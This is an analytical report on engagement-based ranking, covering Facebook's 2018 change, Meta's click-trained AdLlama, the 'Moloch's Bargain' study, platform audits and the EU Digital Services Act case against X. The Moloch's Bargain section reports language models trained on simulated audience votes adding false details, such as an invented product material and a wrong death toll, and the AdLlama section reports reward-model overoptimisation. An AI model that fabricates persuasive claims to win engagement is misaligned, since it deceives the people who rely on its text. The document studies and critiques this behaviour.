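Clementson's argument explains how weak persuasion and a changed supply could coexist, but it can't establish that the supply did change.

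### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented case is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update, which made a significant comment worth 30 likes. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the results. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents. Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

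Political parties in Europe told Facebook much the same, two of its researchers reported in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, "but ultimately 'you use what works.'" Some parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on Facebook.

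These accounts are unusually direct evidence of cause, because the people who wrote the posts explained why they had changed them. But the parties were complaining to the company that controlled their reach, so they had a reason to blame its algorithm. The Polish party is also unnamed in the documents, so its estimate can't be checked.

Outside data only partly support the parties' account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed public Facebook posts by Polish parties for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) carried. He found that a mixture of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to get many shares afterwards. This matches the change in rewards that the parties described, but their posts didn't clearly follow it. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015,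 after losing elections and well before the update. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. But Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the online fighting took place elsewhere. He noted that Law and Justice's main account didn't carry the attacks on LGBT "ideology" that featured in its campaigns.

Spain's figures are hard to interpret too. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm cited by Hagey and Horwitz, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. But that period began in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its formula, and the clashes over Catalan independence that autumn could explain much of the rise. MEMO 98, which monitored parties' Facebook posts in the 2019 European elections, found that some parties campaigned on divisive subjects such as migration,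 while many others ran positive campaigns about the benefits of European integration.

The supply of content can also change without anyone changing their style, because those whose style is already rewarded can grow. Confederation, a far-right Polish party formed in late 2018, was already good at what its social media chief called "emotional messages". By 2021 it had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, though it held only 11 seats in parliament. The left-wing party Razem had to choose between its preferred style and its reach. It found that quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people, but it tried short videos and posting in groups instead, with limited success.

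The update rewarded publishers for posts that started arguments, but it also generally reduced their traffic, because Facebook wanted people to see more from friends and family. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13 per cent lower than in the previous six months and ABC News's was 12 per cent lower. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46 per cent. The update could therefore favour a provocative publisher's angriest posts over its other posts and still send it fewer readers overall.

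### What likes and payments teach

Individuals also get feedback through likes, reposts and followers. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a finding by William Brady and colleagues that each word combining moral judgement with emotion raised a tweet's expected reposts by about 20 per cent. Someone who often tweets about politics could notice a difference of that size.

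A 2021 study by Brady and colleagues tested whether people learn to express outrage when it earns them likes and reposts. The researchers followed Twitter users over time and found that those who received more likes and reposts for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. A scandal could produce the same pattern by making outraged tweets popular and giving people more to be outraged about, so the researchers also ran experiments with a simulated network. When outraged posts earned more likes, participants learned to choose them more often. People also copied the tone of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users' behaviour depended less on how many likes they got.

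This is compatible with the later Bluesky experiment, where an angrier feed had no significant effect on what people posted, because that experiment didn't change the likes their own posts received.

Some platforms also pay creators according to the reactions they attract. When X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023, it based the payments on ads shown among the replies to their posts. A creator could earn more by starting an argument that drew readers. In late 2024 X switched to paying for engagement from its premium subscribers, which removed the direct link to replies, but creators could still earn money from angry reactions. YouTube shares the revenue from ads on a creator's videos, which rewards views, but it limits ads on videos it judges unsuitable for advertisers.

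Payments can encourage provocation as likes do, and they also let people make it their job. It is much less clear how much payments have changed creators' tone. The 2021 study can't show this, because the Twitter users in it were responding to likes and reposts before X paid anyone for them.

### When clickbait and quality compete

Creators can also get more engagement by doing better work. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, use a mathematical model to work out what they do when both routes are open. Each creator publishes one post and chooses its quality, *q*, and its amount of clickbait, *g*. On Twitter, quality might mean careful fact-checking and clickbait might mean offensive or sensational wording. The simplest version has three equations:

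*engagement* = *q* + *g*

*reader's benefit* = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

*creator's cost* = *q* + γ*g*

Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for clickbait, and α is what she gets from a post made with no effort. The relative cost of clickbait, γ, is between 0 and 1, so clickbait is always the less costly way to raise engagement. The platform shows the reader the post with the highest engagement among those that would not make her worse off, since she would refuse to read the others. The creator of the chosen post earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all of them bear the costs of their posts.

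Creators add as much clickbait as readers will tolerate. To add more, they have to improve the post enough that readers still find it worth reading. Clickbait and quality therefore rise together, so the best-researched article may well have a sensational headline.

No single choice is safe, because a rival could always do slightly more and win. Creators instead vary their effort unpredictably. With two creators and with *t* and α both set to 1, the equations give these averages for the post the reader sees:

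| How the platform chooses | Cost of clickbait, γ | Quality | Clickbait | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | either | 0.67 | 0 | **1.67** |
| At random | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When clickbait takes no effort to add, ranking by engagement leads creators to produce as much quality as ranking by quality does, but they also add clickbait until readers gain nothing. Readers would be better off with randomly ranked posts that nobody had worked on, because random ranking removes creators' reason to write clickbait. A study of a fixed collection of posts would miss this benefit, which comes from changing what creators write.

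When clickbait takes more effort to produce, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators still need clickbait to win and spend more of their effort on it. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to exploit them. But readers still gain slightly more when clickbait takes more effort (last column), because creators use less of it. Publishing the formula might therefore improve quality without helping readers.

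The results also change when some readers tolerate far more clickbait than others. Each creator then has to aim at one group and compete for a smaller audience, so all creators invest less in quality. As a result, ranking by quality can bring the platform more engagement than ranking by engagement does. In a version of the model about watch time, engagement ranking can be either better or worse for readers than random recommendations when there are two kinds of reader.

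The model assumes that readers know what a post will be worth to them before they read it, but real clickbait often works because they don't. A platform also can't observe quality directly, so ranking by quality is more a benchmark than something a company could implement.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction that clickbait and quality go together, using survey data on Twitter feeds from Milli and colleagues. They used readers' ratings of a tweet's anger to measure clickbait and its number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets did have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like angry tweets because they agree with them. That would produce the same correlation even if angrier tweets were no better.

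### AdLlama: training ad text on clicks

A political party's social media team learns what works from its own posts and those of its rivals, while a language model can learn it from millions of past results at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for advertising text.

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations of an advertiser's wording. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions in one ad. For the tool's launch in November 2023, Meta trained a language model to imitate a set of rewritten ads. It also trained the newer model, AdLlama, on what people had clicked on.

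Jiang and colleagues started with ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand while keeping the picture, title and audience settings the same. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions, and the dataset contained about 7 million pairs.

They used the pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any ad text a score, *r*. According to the model, text A beats text B with probability

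1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Prediction is difficult partly because chance affects which text wins. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3 per cent and another 3.0 per cent, the worse one will have the higher recorded rate nearly three times in ten after 2,000 impressions each. Facebook's delivery system also decided who saw each version, so some texts may have won because they reached people who click more.

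The last step was to train the language model against these scores. It wrote ad texts, the reward model scored them, and a standard reinforcement learning method made high-scoring texts more likely. The quantity it maximised was, on average,

*reward* − β × *drift* − α × *length*

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from the imitation model's, and the weights β and α set the size of each penalty. The length penalty was included because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The drift penalty discourages strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

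Even with the penalties, after a certain amount of training the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the reward model as the proxy. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose which saved version of the text generator to use.

### What the Facebook test measured

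From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The comparison covered all the ads they created in that period to get a response such as a click or purchase, including ads whose text they had written themselves.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | 6.7% |
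| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | 18.5% |

The number of ads stayed about the same, so advertisers with AdLlama were running more versions of each ad. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that these advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions.

The test was large and randomised, but the estimated improvement of 6.7 per cent is not very precise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent. The improvement is also relative to another language model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with human writers.

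Part of the 6.7 per cent may come from having more texts to choose from, rather than from better wording. Facebook moves spending towards the versions that do best, so an advertiser with more versions has a better chance of including a good one.

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, impressions, ads and variations, but not tone, accuracy or sales. They used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, so AdLlama could have learned to write texts that, like the provocative lamp ad, get more clicks but fewer sales.

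The training formula has no term for truth. The drift penalty keeps the model close to the imitation model's habits, so it does not discourage exaggeration if that is one of them. The main check on false claims was the advertiser, who had to approve each text and usually knew the product, but might be happy to approve an error that made the product look better.

Negative words raised clicks on news headlines in the Upworthy experiments, so a model trained on clicks might learn to write more negatively. Ads for restaurants and shoes may be different, and the AdLlama results don't show whether its texts became more alarming, more cheerful or just clearer.

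### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025) examined accuracy in *Moloch's Bargain*, though with a simulated audience. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the ancient god Moloch's name for situations in which competition makes everyone worse off. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, where El and Zou summarised the result as "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment".

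They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, on three tasks:

- writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods
- writing campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates
- writing social media posts from news articles

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on the pair and voted for one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it, and discards the loser. *Text feedback* adds training to predict the audience's comments, which might teach the model why the message won.

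They tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new items per task. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with their source material and flagged problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Share of contests won | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
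| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | **4.8%** |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | **5.5%** |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and for encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Problems increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and problem, although the models had instructions to be truthful. A pitch for a watch case gained a reference to a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, but the article said at least 78.

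A plausible reason is that the simulated audience saw only the two messages, so it could prefer a specific, vivid detail but could not check whether it was true. Many readers of real ads and posts are in the same position, but some know the subject or look things up, and El and Zou suggest that such readers might discourage false claims.

### Small baselines and simulated judges

The paper's abstract gives much more dramatic figures than the table, such as a "7.5% engagement boost" on social media with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Both come from the table's social media row for Qwen. The 7.5 per cent is how far Qwen's share of contests won was above 50 per cent, not a count of extra likes or comments. The 188.6 per cent is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or from about 17 posts to about 49. That is a substantial change, but most posts were accurate before and after. A reader on Language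 Log had some justification for mocking the decimal point as "spurious precision".

The sales figures are smaller still. The 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract means, for Llama, about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of the checker, which reduces the noise from the checker but doesn't show how much the figures would change if they trained the models again.

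The abstract also combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with the 14.0 per cent rise in deception, but the version of Llama with that sales gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in deception. The version with the 14.0 per cent rise in deception had a 5.9 per cent gain in sales. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

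Two results don't fit the idea that winning an audience leads to deception. Qwen barely improved at sales with either method, yet its misrepresentations rose by 40 to 57 per cent from a very low base. Perhaps training a small model on its own output makes it less accurate, whether or not it becomes more persuasive. Llama won more contests on social media, but its disinformation fell with both methods.

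A person reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, only 20 for each kind of problem, and mostly agreed with them. For misrepresentation, the checker raised no false alarms on ten honest pitches, but ten are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent, which would be higher than the misrepresentation rate it reported. False alarms would affect the figures before and after training alike, so they would be unlikely to create an increase unless the trained models' livelier style triggered them more often.

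Changing the simulated audience also changed some of the results. El and Zou repeated all their experiments with simulated people who had only an age, sex, income, education and type of home area instead of a life story. The models still learned to win. Populism still rose by an average of 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. But disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose by 77 per cent for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections are therefore the more dependable findings, though populism is harder to call a fault because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can express genuine public feeling.

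In the only task tested on real people, participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers what real ones will choose. The participants weren't spending money, though, and the test didn't establish whether they preferred the descriptions that contained false claims.

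Both models are also small by current standards. A stronger model might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or it might find more persuasive ways to mislead. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement on social media.

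## How outsiders audit ranking and ad delivery

Much of the evidence on feeds and ads comes from researchers outside the companies, whose access to data has shrunk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Most researchers now have to *audit* a platform, which means probing its system and inferring from the output how it behaves.

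### Test accounts, recorded feeds and donated data

An automated test account is a program that uses a platform as a person would. If two accounts differ in one habit and then get different feeds, the habit probably caused the difference. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 such accounts to study ads on TikTok in March and April 2026. In one of its two experiments, some accounts only scrolled, while others also liked, commented on or shared a random tenth of the videos. Ads made up 29.4 per cent of the videos overall, and up to 37.6 per cent for accounts that liked or shared. Commenting had no such effect.

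The researchers set up every account twice with identical settings, because TikTok's feed has some randomness. They ran the accounts at the same time so that a big advertising campaign would affect all of them. TikTok blocked the accounts that followed people, so the researchers had to drop that behaviour. They also had to save screenshots of the videos instead of links, because getting a link requires using the share button, and sharing was one of the behaviours they were testing.

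Test accounts also don't behave much like people. These accounts commented only in random emojis, so they could never get into an argument. The blank browsers that Dagtas and colleagues used on YouTube had a similar limitation. Test accounts can show that a feed responds to a habit, but not how many hostile posts ordinary users see.

Milli et al. and Gauthier et al. used browser extensions, which record the feeds of real people with years of history on the platform. The recordings can show what a ranked feed contained, but not which part of the ranking was responsible, because they don't include the posts that the platform considered and rejected. Extensions also usually can't record feeds in phone apps, and people who agree to install one may not be typical users.

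Users can also donate their data to researchers, because EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. These files can cover months of use on a phone, including the time before the study began. They are good evidence of habits, and Sabri and colleagues used donated TikTok data to make the accounts in their second experiment more realistic. But the platform prepares the files, and a list of videos someone watched doesn't include another feed to compare it with.

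### Buying pairs of ads

An auditor can buy two ads that differ in one respect and compare who the platform shows them to and at what price. This method works well for studying the delivery system, as in Ali and colleagues' test with identical-looking ads. It is much less reliable for finding out which ad people respond to more.

Platforms offer a tool called an A/B test, which randomly divides users between two ads. The division determines only which ad each user could see. Within each group, the delivery system still selects the users it predicts will respond to that group's ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this *divergent delivery*.

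In *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*, Stone uses the example of a landscaping company that specialises in native plants and saving water to introduce the problem. Suppose the company tests a calm ad against an alarming one about drought. The platform predicts that keen gardeners will click on the alarming ad, so it shows that ad mostly to them.

| | Calm ad: impressions | Calm ad: clicks | Alarming ad: impressions | Alarming ad: clicks |
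|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen gardeners | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 7,000 | 210 (3%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 3,000 | 24 (0.8%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | **160 (1.6%)** | 10,000 | **234 (2.3%)** |

The calm ad does better with both groups, but the alarming ad seems to win easily overall. If each ad had gone to equal numbers of keen gardeners and other people, the calm ad would have won by 2.5 per cent to 1.9. The company can't correct for this because the platform doesn't report how many keen gardeners saw each ad.

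The test is still useful if the company only wants clicks and will keep advertising through the same system. The alarming ad is then the better choice because the system shows it to a better audience. But the test does not show that alarm attracts people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) criticises presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments, and calls for academics who use these tests to disclose the problem too.

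Donati and Song took several precautions when they compared ads with different comments. They gave each version the same budget, started them together, showed each person an ad only once and asked Facebook to optimise for reach instead of clicks. They ran the campaign for several weeks, until it had reached nearly everyone in each area, which left Facebook little choice about whom to include. The audiences matched in age and gender, though they could still have differed in ways Facebook doesn't report, such as how often people comment.

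These precautions turn off most of the optimisation that critics worry about. To test whether the delivery system favours provocative ads, an auditor has to leave optimisation on and treat the difference in audience and price as the result.

### Experiments with and without a platform's help

Unlike outsiders, a platform can change its real ranking for randomly chosen users, on their phones as well as their computers. Meta did this for thousands of people in the 2020 election experiments. Such experiments are the most direct way to find out what a company's own feed does to its users. But the company decides whether they happen, and it can change the system while they are running, as Meta did with its emergency measures.

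On an open network such as Bluesky, researchers can write the ranking themselves, so they don't need a company's permission to test the effects of ranking by engagement. They can't use this method to learn what X's or Meta's models do, and people who choose an open network may react differently from everyone else.

### What published code leaves open

Reading a platform's code reveals only part of what determines a feed. With the weights X published in August 2026, the hostile post from the earlier example outranks the calm one only if the model gives it more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of a reply. That prediction depends on the data the model learned from, so two companies could run identical code and rank the two posts in opposite orders.

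Without the weights, an auditor reading a ranking system's code can't be sure how it orders a feed, and even a complete copy of the system needs real users' histories to reproduce their feeds. The code can still show what a feed is able to do. An auditor may find a penalty or boost that nobody outside suspected, then look for its effects in real feeds.

### Audits under Article 37

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to give outsiders some of the evidence they lack. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There were about 25 such services by September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Reddit became one of them in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

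Article 37 makes each of these platforms pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that these audits, and the risk reports the platforms write themselves, compare companies' conduct with the risks listed in the law but don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. An auditor could therefore approve a platform's procedure for assessing its feed without measuring what the feed shows.

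Some auditors do reach negative conclusions. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. The figures in the risk reports can be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform or a small part of it.

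Auditors can also be too lenient. X told the European Commission, which enforces these rules, that independent auditors had found its collection of ads compliant. The Commission examined the same collection and found that it did not comply.

### The ad repository X built

Article 39 requires large platforms to list every ad they show in a public, searchable repository until a year after the ad last appeared. Each entry must include the ad's content, who paid for it, how it was targeted and how many people it reached. Platforms don't have to publish clicks, comments or the campaign objective, so even a fully compliant repository wouldn't show whether provocative ads did well because people reacted to them.

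X's ad repository was missing many ads. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) relies partly on a study of ads shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The researcher drew 250 of these ads at random and found only 58 per cent of them in the repository. In a second sample, of ads by large advertisers, about half were missing. An earlier test by the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst had produced better results, but it covered only ten ads shown to one person, which were looked up the next day.

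The study attributed the gaps largely to suspended and deleted accounts. If that's right, the missing ads aren't a random sample. Platforms suspend advertisers for fraud, so a researcher looking for scams in X's repository would miss many of the most relevant ads. Researchers can find such gaps only by comparing the repository with a separate record of the ads people saw.

Searching X's ads was also slow. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that a user had to pick one country, one advertiser and a period, and could not search by an ad's content. The tool then made the browser check for results exactly 100 times, at two seconds each, so even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. X also offered a file of promotional posts with at least 161 million entries, but each entry appeared at least 57 times, so fewer than three million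 were different. A separate connection for automated searches returned an error message, even to a subscriber paying $100 a month.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Those who study risks to the EU and meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, can request data that is already public. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data, which could in principle include how a feed scored particular posts.

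Fabbri reports that X approved no researchers' applications for public data before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8 per cent of applications by that May. It rejected some researchers only because they worked outside the EU, even though their projects concerned risks inside it. Successful applicants got a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. X's terms also banned researchers from collecting public posts with their own software.

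Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law on vetted access never defines "data", which lets platforms interpret it as aggregated, anonymised sets of numbers that they have chosen in advance. An audit of ranking needs much more detailed records, because monthly totals can't show which available posts a feed didn't show a given person.

### The fine against X and what followed

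On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The breaches concerned X's ad repository, researchers' access to its data, and its paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. Fabbri observes that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the evidence, but that a more complex case, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, may need other investigative tools. The decision shows that the Commission can punish a platform for obstructing audits, but it didn't test whether X's ranking promotes hostile posts.

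X then promised a faster repository with better search, free data for eligible researchers and terms that no longer forbid them to collect public posts. The EU's Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Board had good reason for concern, because X's auditors had approved the old repository. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit of the results.

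X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied to support X's case in September 2026, and that a Commission spokesman said the Commission was ready to defend its position. Other companies have had little success using the courts to delay the duty to publish ads. Amazon won a temporary reprieve, but the Court of Justice overturned it.

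### A full audit of engagement effects

The methods have different weaknesses, so a thorough audit would combine several of them. The proposal below uses invented figures to show how an audit could test whether a feed shows people more hostile posts and whether predicted engagement is the reason.

The auditor would record three feeds for each participant at the same moment:

- the full ranked feed
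- the ranked feed without posts from accounts the participant doesn't follow
- a chronological feed, with at most three posts per author so that frequent posters don't fill it

Comparing the first two would show the effect of adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and comparing the last two would show the effect of selecting and reordering posts from followed accounts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of predicted engagement. To measure that effect, the auditor would use Article 40 to request the candidate posts and predicted reactions for consenting participants, then recalculate each feed with the weight on replies set to zero. If the hostile posts drop out, they were in the feed because of their predicted replies.

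People from different political sides would rate a sample of the posts without knowing which feed they came from, and a language model would label the rest. Labelling errors can make amplification look much smaller than it is. Suppose 6 per cent of posts in the ranked feed and 4 per cent in the chronological one are hostile, a true amplification of 1.5. A model that catches 80 per cent of hostile posts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others would label 7.6 and 6.1 per cent as hostile, an apparent amplification of only 1.25. The human ratings let the auditor estimate these error rates and correct for them.

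About 1,000 participants would be enough for a useful answer, if they resemble the platform's users and the audit covers their phones. Suppose each person contributes 100 posts per feed, and the gap between feeds in the share of hostile posts varies across people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average gap would then have a margin of error of about 2 × 8/√1,000, or half a percentage point. Quadrupling the number of people would halve that margin, but doubling the number of posts per person would barely reduce it, because most of the variation is between people. The audit could also use pairs of test accounts, one replying angrily to hostile posts and the other scrolling past them, to measure how quickly the feed changes.

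The auditor would repeat the audit every few months, sometimes without notice, and again after any large change to the ranking. Ideally, the platform would introduce the change for a random half of the participants first, because events such as an election can also change what a ranking promotes, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison risky. With 500 people in each half, the audit could detect a change of a little over one percentage point. The platform would also have to log every adjustment, including temporary ones, so that nobody has to reconstruct them years later.

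Ads need a separate test, which would fill a larger gap in the evidence. The auditor would write perhaps 20 pairs of ads, each with a calm and a provocative version of the same message, and run them from one account with equal budgets. The auditor would set the objective of one group of campaigns to reach, showing each person an ad only once, to measure how similar audiences respond. A second group would have clicks as its objective, and a third would have reactions. If the provocative versions get more impressions per dollar only in the campaigns set to clicks or reactions, the objective is probably the cause.

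Comparing feeds would still miss changes in what people write, an effect Clementson thinks audits should take into account. To look for it, the auditor could track everything a fixed group of publishers posts before and after a ranking change, and what they publish on their own websites over the same period. If their posts become more hostile but their websites don't, the news alone is unlikely to explain the change.

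## Alternatives to ranking by engagement and how they performed

Designers who want a calmer feed can change what the ranking score counts or how it combines predictions, or they can move particular posts after scoring. Researchers have tried all three, often with browser extensions that reorder a real feed before the user sees it. Some tests gave people a new feed for months, while others only re-sorted posts they had already rated, so the evidence for some designs is much stronger than for others.

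### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on which tweets their Twitter participants said they wanted to see. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and the political ones contained less hostility.

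But the hostility fell almost entirely because the selection included fewer tweets from the other political side, and so fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't change significantly. A feed built this way could therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

Ranking tweets by whether readers say they want to see them produces many ties, because there are only three possible scores for twenty tweets. If a reader wants to see seven of the tweets and is indifferent to eight, the last three places go to three of those eight at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, readers saw far fewer hostile tweets and did not see more tweets from their own side. The change was consistent with readers' stated preferences,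 because they had given the tied tweets the same score.

Nobody used either version as a feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have spent less time on it. In addition, about half of the twenty tweets in the pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

People can also state general values instead of judging single posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label how strongly each post expresses 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the system ranks posts by combining the weights with the labels. In one experiment with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves and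 watched their feed change.

Participants then saw the new feed beside their usual X feed, without labels, and could tell which was which, though less reliably when they had adjusted several values at once. The order of posts in the two feeds was almost unrelated. The average correlation was 0.06 on a measure that compares pairs of posts, so only about 53 per cent of pairs kept their order. These experiments show that the controls work, but not that people would enjoy the feed over time or that it would be less hostile, since a post can express loyalty or tradition by insulting someone.

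The main drawback of both approaches is the effort they require. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' feed interviews reported no significant extra burden, but a comparison group that got similar instructions in writing, without an interviewer, ended up with feeds no better than their first attempt. According to Cunningham and colleagues, few people use feed controls when platforms offer them. The default ranking therefore determines what most people see.

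### Moving hostile political posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, left X's ranking in place except that they moved hostile political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

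The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and ran two experiments at the same time. In one, a browser extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group, and the changes to the feeds lasted a week.

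| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth after the experiment are imprecise (the 95 per cent range for the first effect is 0.15 to 4.06), but two separate groups moved in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

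The extension removed about 85 hostile posts a day from the average feed in one experiment and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects on warmth were similar. This may be because the added posts all came from the participant's own side and so would mostly have attacked the other party, while the removed posts also included attacks on the participant's side.

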